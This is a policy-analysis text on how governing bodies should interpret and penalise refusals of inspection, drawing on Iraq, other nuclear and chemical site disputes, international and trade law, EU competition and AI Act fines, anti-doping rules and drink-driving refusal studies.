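The political scientist Gregory Koblentz, on whose research Coe and Vaynman build their account of Iraq, argues that Iraq blocked inspectors to protect Saddam from assassination and overthrow. The best evidence for this explanation is the captured recordings, in which Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime's internal security. They had no obvious reason to fake this worry in front of one another. The list of blocked sites also fits, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Special Security Organization had once hidden weapons documents and an Iraq that still had weapons would probably have blocked the same sites.

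Koblentz's explanation accounts well for Iraq's refusals to open palaces, but much less well for its refusals to hand over documents. Saddam did not live at Air Force headquarters, and a list of bombs dropped in the 1980s would not have helped anyone find him. The explanation also can't account for refusals in the first few years, when Iraq was hiding a weapons programme.

A second theory, *deterrence by doubt*, is that Saddam wanted his enemies, above all Iran, to think he might still be armed. The Iraq Survey Group favoured it, mainly because of what Saddam and his colleagues said in custody. Saddam feared that inspections would expose Iraq's weakness to Iran. One of his former ministers thought he was too proud to admit that his weapons programmes had come to nothing. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, said that Saddam's boasting had persuaded many of his generals that Iraq had weapons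 of mass destruction, and that the generals were surprised to learn in December 2002 that it had none.

The Survey Group itself acknowledged that prisoners facing trial are poor witnesses. Many avoided incriminating themselves or blamed people who were dead or had fled. A leader also sounds cleverer saying he was bluffing Iran than saying he couldn't find a way out of sanctions. Records from before the war offer less support for the bluffing explanation. Pauly found no new evidence for deterrence by doubt in them, and even the Survey Group's witnesses said that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy. Iraq also kept telling the world that it had disarmed, which would have undermined a bluff. Saddam may have let his generals believe in a secret weapon to keep up their morale, but that wouldn't show that he blocked inspectors to frighten Iran.

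Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's earlier lies had trapped it. Admitting more about its old programmes would make other governments less willing to lift sanctions, but the sanctions would stay anyway if Iraq kept denying what it had done. By 2002, new admissions of past deception would strengthen the case for war. She also argues that Saddam couldn't get his own subordinates to co-operate reliably. According to the abstract of one of her talks, which draws on new primary sources, this was a far greater problem in 2002 and 2003 than outsiders realised.

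Saddam had trouble getting officials to obey him partly because they feared him. They worried that a new disclosure would anger him even when he had authorised it. Their orders were also contradictory. In 1996 and 1997 weapons scientists had to sign statements promising to hand over any documents they had kept, with death as the penalty for refusing, and one ministry collected rooms full of paper. A year later Saddam's new committee was destroying documents so that inspectors wouldn't find them. An official with an old file at home could reasonably have concluded that it was safest to say nothing.

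Pauly thinks this puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. He argues that Iraq stopped co-operating because its leaders decided that nothing they did would end the sanctions. In August 1991 Saddam complained that he had given up his weapons and not received "even a piece of bread" in return. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said publicly that she disagreed with governments that wanted sanctions lifted if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Shortly before inspections collapsed in 1998, he assured them in a recorded meeting that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw". Pauly acknowledges that his theory does not explain why Saddam let inspectors return in November 2002, though fear of invasion seems a good enough reason.

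Most of these explanations can be true together. Fear for Saddam's life best explains the closed palaces, the cheater's dilemma best explains the missing documents, and the hopelessness of getting sanctions lifted explains why Iraq gave up on inspections altogether in 1998. Deterrence by doubt, which has the weakest evidence, is harder to combine with the others because it implies that Saddam didn't want the world to be sure he had disarmed.

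The explanations suggest different remedies. If Iraq was protecting Saddam, inspectors with no links to the CIA might have got further. If it was afraid to admit old lies, a promise not to punish past violations would have helped more. If it expected sanctions to continue whatever it did, the Security Council needed to make a believable offer to lift them. If it wanted to be suspected, none of these remedies would have worked.

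### Other sites that inspectors eventually saw

Foreign inspectors have eventually reached disputed sites in several other countries.

In the summer of 1993 the United States accused the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it and rejected American demands to search the ship, which spent weeks waiting in the Gulf. China then agreed to let Saudi officials, with American advisers, search the ship in the Saudi port of Dammam. They found none of the chemicals. The United States declined to apologise and said it had acted in good faith on its intelligence.

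Five years later, American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building an underground reactor or a plutonium plant at Kumchang-ri. North Korea demanded $300 million for a visit. It let Americans in after the United States promised a large amount of food aid, though American officials said the aid was not a payment. In May 1999 the visitors found a mostly empty network of tunnels, badly suited to either purpose. They returned a year later and saw no important change. The Arms Control Association counts American visits to North Korean underground sites among the inspections that governments improvise for a particular crisis, usually without detailed legal rules.

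In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in Syria's eastern desert. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the spot. It allowed the IAEA one visit, in June 2008, and samples from that visit contained uranium particles. Syria then refused to let inspectors return, and for years it also kept them out of three other places that they thought were connected. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the bombed building was very likely a nuclear reactor. It took samples at the three other places in 2024, and in September 2025 it reported processed uranium at one of them, some of it consistent with the conversion of uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide.

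In early 2003 Iran said that the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, had made centrifuge parts but had never used nuclear material. Iran limited the IAEA's access and refused to allow sampling until August, when inspectors could see that the building had been renovated. The samples still contained enriched uranium. Many of the uranium particles probably came from imported second-hand parts, but in October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas, which contradicted its earlier statement.

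Iran did let inspectors into Turquzabad, a warehouse site also in Tehran. Israel publicly named the site in September 2018, and by the time the IAEA visited in February 2019, Iran had removed the containers stored there. The agency's samples contained processed uranium, and over the following years Iran gave explanations that the agency didn't find credible. Iran refused access to two other undeclared places for several months in 2020, and inspectors found uranium at both when they got in.

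| Case | Refused or delayed | What access showed | Confidence in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Yinhe*, 1993 | A search of the ship, for several weeks | None of the suspected chemicals | High, because the inspectors searched the cargo and the ship had not reached port to unload |
| Kumchang-ri, 1998–99 | A visit to the tunnels, for about nine months | No reactor or plutonium plant | High for what was there in 1999, lower for what North Korea had planned |
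| Dair Alzour, from 2008 | Return visits, and three connected places for years | Uranium at the bombed site and at one connected place | High that Syria hid nuclear work, lower for the details, because it cleared the ruins |
| Kalaye Electric, 2003 | Full access and sampling, for about six months | Enriched uranium, followed by an admission | High |
| Turquzabad, 2018–19 | A credible explanation, after Iran had removed the containers | Processed uranium | High that nuclear material or contaminated equipment had been there, low for where it went |

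Three of the five sites in the table held traces of undeclared nuclear work, but five cases are too few to conclude that a refusal means guilt about 60% of the time. One more case would change the figure to 50% or 67%. The figure also depends on what counts as a refusal, because excluding Turquzabad would leave two of four sites with such traces.

The cases are also a biased sample. Foreign intelligence agencies already suspected all five places, so the probability of a violation was high before any inspection was refused. The table also omits sites that never opened, such as the two at Nyongbyon. If guilty governments hold out longest, leaving these sites out would make refusal look like weaker evidence of a violation than it is. The sample could also be biased the other way, if officials prefer to publicise suspicions that turned out to be right.

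Even a complete list of refusals would not be enough to calculate a likelihood ratio. That would also require knowing how many governments with nothing to hide let inspectors in, and how many guilty ones did. Those visits attract little attention, especially when inspectors miss a violation.

Several of these governments had time to change the site before inspectors arrived. Uranium found in a building after a renovation is still convincing evidence, because cleaning doesn't create traces. A clean result after a long delay is much less convincing, because the traces may have been removed. North Korea had nine months to take equipment out of Kumchang-ri, and the result there is credible mainly because the country couldn't easily have changed the size and shape of the tunnels. If the Americans had been looking for documents or a few kilograms of plutonium, they would have learned almost nothing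 from finding the tunnels empty.

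## Rules for drawing conclusions from withheld evidence

A governing body usually has to rule on a refusal before anyone has seen inside the site. Courts and trade tribunals face a similar problem when one side holds evidence that the other can't get, and they have developed rules for what they may conclude when it is withheld. A tribunal may hold this against the party that withheld the evidence, but it will seldom decide a case on that alone.

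### The Corfu Channel mines

The starting point in international law is the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), a dispute between Britain and Albania. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters near the Greek island of Corfu. Britain put its losses at 44 dead and 42 injured. It demanded compensation, but most of the evidence of who had laid the mines and who had watched was in places Britain couldn't search.

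Britain hardly tried to prove that Albania, which had no navy, had laid the mines itself. It argued harder that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, and produced a former Yugoslav naval officer who said he had seen the crews loading mines. The court found the evidence too uncertain to support "a charge of such exceptional gravity against a State". Britain finally argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them.

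The court held that a state's control over its territory doesn't by itself prove that the state knew what happened there, or shift the burden of proof. Other states may still ask it for an explanation, and it can't just answer that it knows nothing. Because a state's exclusive control often keeps a victim from getting direct proof, the court allowed the victim, in this case Britain, "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". But those inferences had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

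By 11 votes to 5, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the British ships. The court inferred this knowledge from two sets of facts. First, Albania had watched the Corfu Channel so closely that its guns had fired towards two British cruisers in May 1946. After Britain found the minefield, Albania protested about the British ships but not about the mines, and it opened no inquiry, although Greece had started one immediately. Second, the court's experts calculated that the minelayers had needed at least two hours and had come within about 500 metres of the shore. When the experts tested a blacked-out boat on a moonless night, observers at a coastal monastery saw and heard it.

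Judge Zoričić disagreed, pointing out that nobody knew the date of the minelaying or the weather that night, and that Albania's new government had no experience of international practice. His point about inexperience is good, because a confused government might fail to open an inquiry. The visibility test is harder to dismiss, though its result depended on normal weather and attentive lookouts.

Britain had also collected evidence itself. In November 1946 its minesweepers cleared the channel against Albania's express wishes, and Britain later argued that it had to secure the mines before anyone removed them. The court unanimously held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. It called the supposed right to intervene "the manifestation of a policy of force" and said that in practice only the most powerful states could use it. The court treated Albania's stalling as an extenuating circumstance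 and still relied on the mines as evidence. On this reasoning, a state that keeps inspectors out may have the facts decided against it, but keeping them out doesn't give other states a right to enter by force.

### Canada's aircraft financing

In 1999 the appeal judges of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled on Brazil's complaint that Canada was illegally subsidising exports of regional aircraft. One question was whether Canada's export finance agency had given the buyer ASA better terms than ASA could have got commercially. The panel that first heard the case had asked Canada for the terms, and Canada had refused.

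Canada's first excuse was that Brazil had not yet made a *prima facie* case, meaning one strong enough to win if the other side has no effective answer. The judges replied that a party can't decide for itself whether its opponent's case is strong enough to need an answer. Canada also pleaded business confidentiality, which the judges found unpersuasive. Canada itself had proposed the panel's procedures for protecting confidential information, and the panel had made only one change to them. Canada then called them inadequate, but later asked the appeal judges to adopt the same procedures.

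The WTO Appellate Body held that Canada had a duty to answer, even though the rule says only that members "should respond promptly and fully". Without such a duty, a government could control which facts a panel saw. The Appellate Body also held that a panel may draw an adverse inference from a refusal before the other side has made a *prima facie* case. The inference must follow reasonably from the facts and is not a punishment. In this case, the withheld terms were relevant and evidently existed, Canada had them, and they were not public.

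Brazil still lost on this point. The panel had declined to draw the inference because Brazil had not tried to show that the financing was cheaper than the market rate. The appeal judges said they "might well have concluded" otherwise, but they thought the panel had acted within its discretion. They left its finding of "not proven" in place and noted that Brazil could bring another complaint. Canada had therefore broken its duty to provide evidence without losing on that issue. To discourage this, the appeal judges said panels should be willing to warn parties during a case that a refusal may count against them.

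The rules are firmer for some other subsidy disputes. In those disputes, a panel "should draw adverse inferences" from non-cooperation, after considering advice on whether the requests were reasonable and how hard the parties tried to comply. The panel should not ordinarily ask for more information to complete the record if that information would help the party that unreasonably withheld it.

### Filling the gap without punishing

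Trade officials routinely deal with missing evidence in anti-dumping cases, which concern companies that export goods for less than their normal price, usually the price in their home market. Investigators in the importing country need the exporter's records. If the exporter withholds them, the investigators may use the "facts available", meaning whatever other information they can find. Under WTO rules, where practicable, they should check this information against independent sources, such as import statistics and customs returns. Under the same rules, withholding information "could lead to a result which is less favourable" than co-operating.

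An invented example shows how a less favourable result differs from a punishment. Suppose three exporters open their books and are found to be selling at 5%, 10% and 20% below the normal price, and a fourth refuses. If investigators assume the fourth is at the average, about 12%, it gains by refusing if its true figure is 20%. Assuming 20% removes that gain, and is reasonable if a company with a lower figure would probably have shown its records. Assuming 200% would be a fine, because the evidence gives no basis for that figure.

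Canada later challenged an American practice on these grounds. American investigators asked companies to list any other government assistance they had received. If they discovered assistance a company hadn't listed, they treated it as a subsidy that justified extra duties. A WTO panel found the practice inconsistent with the "facts available" rule for subsidy cases. Unlisted assistance shows that the company's answer was incomplete, but the assistance might still not be a subsidy.

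Officials may also have to explain why they did not draw an adverse inference. In a 2026 case at the U.S. Court of International Trade, the union USW complained that the Commerce Department had ignored its claims that a tyre maker in Thailand had failed to co-operate to the best of its ability. The deciding issue was how much explanation the department owed.

### When a refusal may count against a party

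Taken together, these cases suggest five conditions for an adverse inference:

- The party controls the evidence, and the evidence exists. Iraq had burned many of the records it needed to satisfy resolution 1441, so failing to produce them in 2002 revealed little about what weapons it still had.
- The party had a duty to produce it.
- The party had a fair chance to do so, with a clear request, enough time and preferably a warning.
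- The party gave no adequate reason for withholding it. An old claims commission for Mexico and the United States, which the WTO judges cited, took account of a failure to produce evidence only if it was "unexplained".
- Other evidence points the same way, even if it could not prove the case alone.

The first four conditions remove innocent explanations for the refusal, which raises the likelihood ratio. The fifth raises the prior probability of a violation.

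Four of these conditions clearly held for North Korea in 1993. The remaining one, concerning its reason for refusing, is debatable because North Korea had some grounds to fear that inspectors would pass military information to its enemies. But it had turned down Blix's offer to discuss protecting that information, so an adverse inference would have been fair.

### Secrecy as a reason

In the Corfu Channel case, the court accepted Britain's plea of military secrecy. Albania argued that the British ships had come partly to spy on its coastal defences. A British commander's report mentioned studying those defences "with reference to XCU", a set of naval orders. The court asked for the orders, but Britain refused to produce them, and its witnesses wouldn't answer questions about them.

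The International Court of Justice drew no adverse conclusion, because it thought it could judge the voyage by what the ships did. Their guns were in the normal peacetime position, and none fired even after two ships struck mines. This was generous to Britain, since the commander's words seemed to connect the orders with looking at the defences. The decision makes more sense if the question was how the ships behaved than if it was why they had come.

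Canada's confidentiality claim failed because the panel had offered to protect the information. The panel also didn't accept Cabinet and ministerial privilege as a reason for withholding other material.

A governing body can combine the two approaches. It should first check whether other evidence settles the question, as the ships' conduct did at Corfu. Such evidence is much less likely to be available at a closed weapons site, so the body should then offer a way to protect the secret, such as managed access. If the inspected party refuses an offer that would have met its concern, the body can reasonably draw an adverse inference. The party may still keep its secret, but the body need not assume that the hidden evidence is favourable.

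### Inference, presumption or proof

How much a refusal matters also depends on whether the rules permit an inference of violation from it, create a rebuttable presumption of violation, or treat it as conclusive proof. Suppose the secret paint factory's government turns inspectors away, and a council must decide whether the factory makes nerve agent. The refusal is a procedural breach under all three rules, but the finding on nerve agent depends on which rule applies.

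| Rule | No other evidence | The government offers delivery records and a clean waste-water test | Inspectors later get in and find only paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted inference | The council may find a violation, but probably shouldn't | Probably no violation | No violation |
| Rebuttable presumption | Violation | No violation, if the evidence persuades the council | No violation |
| Conclusive proof | Violation | Violation | Violation |

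A permitted inference lets the council consider everything it knows, but the inspected party can't predict the result. Canada took that risk successfully. A presumption makes refusal riskier and gives the party that holds the evidence a reason to produce it. It works well when an innocent party can easily clear itself, as the paint factory could, but badly when a government, like Iraq's, no longer has the records to do so. The Corfu Channel court declined to apply a presumption just because Albania controlled the water.

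A rule of conclusive proof is really a way to control behaviour, because it applies even when everyone knows the conclusion is false. *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent* (Seidmann and Stein, 2000) mentions an American example that works against the police: if officers question a suspect in custody without first giving the required warnings, courts treat any confession as involuntary, even if the suspect spoke freely. Applied to inspections, such a rule would classify a paint factory as a nerve agent plant if inspectors were refused entry. If the parties want to discourage refusals, it would be more honest to penalise the refusal itself.

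### Does a right to silence help the innocent?

In American criminal courts, by contrast, jurors generally may not treat a suspect's refusal to answer police questions in custody, or a defendant's refusal to testify, as evidence of guilt. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought such a right helped only the guilty, because innocent people are eager to explain themselves. His reasoning resembles the unravelling argument, in which only the worst types stay silent.

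Seidmann and Stein argue, against Bentham, that the right to silence protects innocent suspects even though they rarely use it. For example, a witness might see a burglar but be unable to tell him from a man who was delivering a parcel nearby. The real delivery man tells the police the truth but can't prove it. If jurors may hold silence against a suspect, the burglar has to say something, so he sometimes claims to be the delivery man. He would always tell that story if jurors always believed it, so they sometimes convict people who tell it, including the real delivery man.

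Now suppose suspects have a right to silence. The burglar doesn't know what the witness has told the police, and a lie that contradicts the witness would probably convict him. He says nothing, because silence avoids that risk and the other evidence may be too weak to convict him. Only innocent people now claim to have been delivering parcels, so jurors can believe them. Seidmann and Stein call the mixing of guilty and innocent stories *pooling*, and they think the right is valuable because it reduces pooling.

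The argument works only when the evidence is of intermediate strength. If it is weak, jurors would acquit the delivery man anyway, and the right to silence helps only the burglar. If it is very strong, the burglar would be convicted even if he stayed silent, so he doesn't use the right. The argument also needs a demanding standard of proof, because under a low one the burglar couldn't rely on silence and would go back to lying. Seidmann (2005) developed a formal version in *The Effects of a Right to Silence* and reported that the best data are inconsistent with competing models but not with this one.

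Unlike suspects, who never agreed to questioning, states have agreed to inspection. Their consent weakens any claim that they are entitled to say nothing. But it doesn't answer Seidmann and Stein's argument, because a guilty government has the same incentive to lie whether or not it has signed a treaty.

A better reply is that inspectors mostly want physical evidence. Seidmann and Stein would not protect a driver who refuses a breathalyser, because a drunk driver can't use the test to pass as sober. Swabs that inspectors take at places they choose are similar. If a guilty government lets the inspectors in, the samples are likely to distinguish it from an innocent one, so the argument doesn't support refusing the visit.

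The argument against penalising silence is stronger when inspectors depend on the inspected party's honesty. Seidmann and Stein compare two US Supreme Court cases about documents. In one, investigators wanted a taxpayer's papers that they already knew existed, and the court gave no protection. In the other, investigators demanded all documents on a man's sources of income. He had to find and select 13,120 pages, and the court protected him because the investigators were relying on him to choose truthfully. By analogy, a government that refuses to hand over a particular reactor logbook deserves more suspicion than one that fails to produce every document about an old weapons programme. Harsh penalties for silence about the old programme may lead guilty governments to submit false accounts, which makes true ones harder to believe.

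Governments can fake physical evidence too, if they have enough time. Iraq built a clean replica of its centrifuge laboratory, and a strict rule against refusal could encourage more staged visits like that. Faster inspections and better sampling seem safer than a right to refuse, because a government that keeps inspectors out may still be building its weapon, unlike a burglar, whose crime is over by the time the police ask about it.

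In Leshem's model, silence can be safer than speech for innocent suspects. A government that has no banned weapons but fears an attack if inspectors prove it has none is in a similar position. Its refusal is a reason to look for other evidence, but a rule that treated refusal as conclusive proof of a violation would condemn it unfairly.

Seidmann and Stein accept adverse inferences in American civil cases, where wrongly taking a dollar from one side is as bad as wrongly taking it from the other. Even in those cases, federal courts don't find a party liable because of silence alone. A treaty body's finding resembles a civil judgment if it leads to more questions or a suspended benefit, but is closer to a criminal conviction if it could lead to air strikes. A refusal and some moderately suspicious purchases might justify demanding another inspection. A council should require much stronger evidence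 before it announces that a government has nerve agent, especially if a hostile neighbour is waiting for a reason to attack.

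## Penalties for refusing compared with penalties for being caught

A governing body can penalize a refusal to be inspected without deciding what the refusal proves. If the penalty is large enough, even a violator will let the inspectors in. How large it must be depends mainly on what the violator expects to lose from the inspection.

### When a violator prefers to admit inspectors

A violator that receives a request for access compares two costs. If it admits the inspectors, they find the violation with probability p, and it then pays a penalty F. It also loses s, the value of any unrelated secrets that the visit exposes. Admitting them therefore costs pF + s on average. If it refuses, it pays a penalty R but gains g from the extra time, which it might use to move equipment or finish the forbidden work. Refusing therefore costs R − g. The violator prefers to admit the inspectors when:

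R > pF + s + g

Suppose F is 100, inspections catch 70% of violations, the secrets are worth 10 and the extra time is worth 15. R must then exceed 70 + 10 + 15, or 95.

In this example R can be slightly smaller than F, because inspectors miss 30% of violations. If they missed only 10%, R would have to exceed 115. The penalty for refusing therefore has to rise when inspections improve, for example when an inspectorate buys better sampling equipment.

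A harsher penalty for the violation has the same effect. Suppose R is 100, so the violator admits inspectors and expects to lose 80. If the parties double F to 200, the violator would expect to lose 150 by admitting inspectors, so it refuses and loses 85. Doubling the penalty raises the violator's expected loss by only 5. However large F becomes, a violator that can refuse never has to lose more than R − g.

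A compliant party has no violation for inspectors to find and nothing to gain from delay. If the risk of a false finding is negligible, it admits inspectors once the penalty for refusing, R, exceeds the value of its secrets, s. A party whose secrets are worth 10 therefore admits them long before R reaches 95. One whose secrets are worth 150 still refuses at that level and accepts the penalty, even though its only breach of the agreement is keeping the inspectors out.

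These parties also affect what a refusal reveals. Suppose 90% of parties value their secrets at 10 and the other 10% value them at 150, with the same split among violators and compliant parties. If the other figures are unchanged, a violator that values its secrets at 150 admits inspectors only if R exceeds 235.

| Penalty for refusing | Violators who refuse | Compliant parties who refuse | Likelihood ratio |
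|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 50 | 100% | 10% | 10 |
| 100 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 200 | 10% | None | Every refuser is a violator |
| 240 | None | None | Nobody refuses |

A penalty of 100 gets inspectors into 90% of the violators' sites, but the remaining refusals are no evidence of guilt, because only parties with valuable secrets still refuse. The penalty in the earlier example raised the likelihood ratio from 12 to 30 because it discouraged compliant parties from refusing more than it discouraged violators, which won't always happen. A governing body that fines refusers heavily may be making a mistake if it also treats refusal as strong evidence of a violation.

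Raising the penalty to 200 makes refusals informative again, but only by forcing innocent parties to give up secrets worth 150 to them. Managed access solves the same problem with a smaller loss. If covering some equipment cuts that loss from 150 to 10, a penalty of 100 is enough to get inspectors into every site.

The condition also assumes that refusing ends the matter. If other evidence would expose the refuser anyway with probability q, the condition becomes:

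R > (p − q)F + s + g

When q is 50%, R only has to exceed 45. If inspectors can force their way in soon after a refusal, the violator faces the same chance of being caught and loses the same secrets whether or not it refuses. R then only has to exceed g, which is 15.

### Fines in European law

Under Regulation 1/2003, part of the European Union's competition rules, the European Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for obstructing an inspection, which includes refusing entry, withholding business records and breaking a seal. The maximum fine for taking part in a cartel is 10%. If refusing ended the investigation, a guilty company facing both maximums would refuse whenever it thought its chance of being caught was above 10%, even if it had no other secrets to protect and no use for the extra time.

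But refusing doesn't end the investigation. If a company opposes an inspection, the national authorities must help the Commission's inspectors get in, with the police if necessary. The company gains little but time, so the fine only has to outweigh the value of that time. The Commission can also treat obstruction as an aggravating circumstance when it sets the cartel fine, and it can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company keeps refusing. These daily payments add up slowly, taking 73 days at the maximum rate to reach another 1% of annual turnover.

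A guilty company may do better to admit inspectors and then interfere with the evidence than to refuse entry. In 2008 the European Commission fined the German energy company E.ON Energie €38 million over a broken seal on a room where inspectors had left documents overnight. In 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages during an inspection. Both fines were far below the maximum of 1% of turnover. Destroying evidence lowers the probability of being caught, so a rule that punished only refusal would encourage violators to do that instead.

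Article 101 of the EU's AI Act sets the same maximum fine for providers of general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks, such as large language models) whether they break their obligations or fail to give the European Commission access to a model for an evaluation. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed the Commission to start imposing these fines in August 2026.

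For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million for refusing an evaluation and the same for a breach. If an evaluation would reveal a breach 70% of the time, a guilty provider that admits the evaluators expects to pay €420 million. Refusing costs €180 million more, so the fine deters refusal only if secrecy and delay are worth less than that to the provider. The risk to its secrets may be manageable because the Commission can ask for access through a programming interface, although it can also ask for source code.

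The delay is a bigger problem, because a few extra months of selling an unchanged model could easily be worth more to this provider than €180 million, which is little more than three days of its turnover. In addition, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern about that risk, so blocking the evaluation may postpone those measures.

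These figures are maximums, and the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the offence. If it treated denied access as a procedural offence and fined it at a tenth of the rate for a substantive breach, the AI Act would have the same gap between the two penalties as competition law. The Commission would also find it much harder to force access to a model than to an office.

### Bans for athletes who avoid tests

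Anti-doping rules come closer to satisfying the condition. Under the 2021 World Anti-Doping Code, an athlete who refuses or evades a test normally gets a four-year ban, the same as for deliberately taking a steroid. The ban is two years if an athlete failed to give a sample but can show that this was unintentional. An athlete who tests positive has more ways to reduce the punishment, and may get only a reprimand if the drug came from a contaminated supplement and the athlete was not significantly at fault.

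If a test would catch a doped athlete 70% of the time, taking it leads to an average ban of 2.8 years, against four years for refusing. For the athlete to take the test, the 1.2-year difference has to outweigh s and g. For most athletes s is small, since the test takes only a little time and some privacy. The value of delay, g, is also small, even though some drugs leave the body within days, because an athlete serving a ban can't use the drug to win anything. A penalty that takes away the benefit of cheating therefore both raises R and lowers g.

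The weak point in anti-doping rules is their treatment of absent athletes. Leading athletes have to say where testers can find them, but an athlete who is somewhere else has only missed a test. Three missed tests or filing failures within 12 months make a violation, and the normal ban is then two years. A doped athlete therefore does better to be out when the tester calls than to refuse, at least the first two times. The relevant R is the lowest penalty for any way of keeping inspectors out, so the FDA's rule, which treats delay and refusal alike, is better designed.

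### Do refusal rates respond to penalties?

The best evidence comes from American drink-driving law, because penalties for refusal vary by state and police request many tests, with almost 200,000 requests recorded in California alone in 2011. Under *implied consent* laws, which began in New York in 1953, anyone who drives has agreed in advance to take an alcohol test if the police lawfully ask for one. A driver who refuses usually loses their licence for some months. Failing the test may also lead to losing the licence, and exposes the driver to a criminal conviction that is harder for prosecutors to get without a test result.

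*Breath Test Refusal Rates in the United States* (Namuswe, Coleman and Berning, 2014) reports a mean refusal rate of 24% for 2011, with a range from 1% in Puerto Rico to 82% in Florida. These are the latest national figures, and the mean had stayed between 19% and 25% since 1987.

Rhode Island looks like a clear case of drivers refusing an alcohol test because the penalty for refusing was lighter than the penalty for a conviction. In 1987, 71% of drivers there refused the test, the highest rate among the 40 states in *Implied Consent Refusal Impact* (Jones, Joksch and Wiliszowski, 1991). A conviction for drink-driving meant posting a bond of about $1,000 to $2,500, and the insurance to cover it could cost as much as $5,400 a year. Refusing the test meant a 90-day suspension, a fine of no more than $700 and some community service.

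When Jones and colleagues compared the other 39 states, the pattern was much weaker. The ratio between the two licence suspensions, their closest variable to R/F, was not consistently associated with refusal rates. Refusals were consistently less common where a refuser could not get a restricted licence to drive to work, where the suspension was longer, and where the police arrested more drivers for drink-driving. The researchers warned readers not to take their significance levels literally because they had tried so many combinations of variables, and some of the results depended on very few states.

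The suspension ratio was probably a poor measure of what drivers stood to lose. In 30 of the 49 states that suspended licences for a first refusal, the suspension was longer than the one for drink-driving. But 47 states had no jail penalty for a first refusal, while every state allowed jail for drink-driving. Drivers therefore had a reason to refuse if they mostly feared jail, and to take the test if they mostly feared losing their licence. Drivers with earlier alcohol offences faced much harsher sentences if convicted again, and in Illinois 41% of them refused, compared with 27% of other drivers. This fits the condition, although repeat offenders may also drink more or know the system better.

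*Breath Test Refusals in DWI Enforcement* (Zwicker, Hedlund and Northrup, 2005) made a simpler comparison, using figures from around 2001. The average refusal rate was 17.6% in states where refusal was a crime and 26% elsewhere. Only seven states in the first group had usable figures, and rates varied so much within each group that the difference was not statistically significant. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, cites the paper for the view that refusal rates appear lower where refusing has worse consequences than failing, which the averages support only weakly.

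A before-and-after comparison within one state avoids some of these problems. Minnesota was among the first states to make refusal a crime, at first only for drivers who had recently lost a licence over alcohol. *Causes and Consequences of Implied Consent Test Refusal* (Ross, Simon and colleagues, 1995) found that the law slightly lowered the refusal rate and increased convictions for alcohol-related offences.

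Minnesota later raised F, which tested the other side of the condition. From January 1998, drivers with a blood alcohol reading of 0.20 or more, twice the limit at the time, faced a mandatory minimum jail sentence and double the usual loss of licence. Officials worried that more drivers would refuse the test, but McCartt and Northrup (2004), in *Enhanced Sanctions for Higher BACs*, found that the refusal rate fell from 12.7% in 1997 to 10.5% in 2000 among first offenders and stayed at about 22% among repeat offenders. They attribute this to the state's strong penalties for refusing.

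That is plausible, since a high penalty for refusing leaves room to raise the penalty for being caught before anyone switches to refusing. But the study had no comparison state, and the same bill raised penalties for repeat offences. Only about one first offender in six had a reading that high, and drunk drivers can't know their reading before the test, so an increase in refusals among the drunkest drivers might have been too small to show up in the total.

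Certainty of punishment may matter as much as severity. *Breath Test Refusals and Their Effect on DWI Prosecutions* (Jones and Nichols, 2012) studied five local areas in different states. Ramsey County in Minnesota and Omaha in Nebraska had the highest conviction rates, and their states had the lowest refusal rates. Both states made refusal a crime with the same consequences as a drink-driving conviction, which is consistent with the condition. But prosecutors in both places also charged a very high share of arrested drivers, so the penalties, the high charging rates or both could explain the low refusal rates.

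The same study raises doubts about whether refusing helps drivers. Refusers were much less likely to be convicted in only one of the five areas. In three the conviction rates were similar, and in Ramsey County refusers did worse. In terms of the condition, q was often close to p, because an officer who has watched someone fail to walk in a straight line has other evidence. In earlier figures from Jones and colleagues, the share of refusers who escaped a drink-driving conviction was 58.5% in Illinois but 91.5% in Virginia.

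Many drivers also don't know the penalties, so the penalties can't influence their choice. In Connecticut, first offenders made up 75% of refusers, although failing the test would have restricted their driving less and led to the same outcome in the criminal case. Officials and lawyers there told Zwicker and colleagues that these drivers often didn't understand the consequences. In Oklahoma, where everyone interviewed agreed that refusing was the better choice, most first offenders reportedly took the test. Ross and colleagues concluded from interviews in Minnesota that drivers refuse out of confusion or hostility as well as calculation.

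The figures are also unreliable. Florida's refusal rate apparently rose from 40% in 2005 to 82% in 2011, although the state had already made a second refusal a crime. This is weak evidence that the penalty failed, because Florida probably missed many of the tests that drivers agreed to take. It reported 26,777 requests for 2011, fewer than Minnesota, which has less than a third of its population. Namuswe and colleagues warn that most states had no central records and many didn't log a request unless the driver refused or failed.

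Based on these studies, tougher penalties for refusing probably reduce refusals a little, particularly where prosecution is also likely. The studies can't be used to estimate how much R must rise to reduce refusals by a given amount. According to NHTSA, no study has examined whether such penalties reduce alcohol-related crashes, the most important outcome.

Recent changes to state law may provide better evidence. Under Laws of Florida (2025), even a first refusal is a misdemeanour, effective 1 October 2025 according to the Florida Senate. In New Hampshire, refusing and failing a test have both carried a six-month suspension, and officials put the refusal rate at 68%. News From The States' *New law adds harsher punishment for drivers who refuse Breathalyzer* (2026) reports that the suspension for refusing will rise to nine months in 2027. This comes close to changing only the penalty for refusing.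 But drivers who refuse in New Hampshire have often been able to plead guilty to a lesser charge, and three more months of suspension may not outweigh that benefit.

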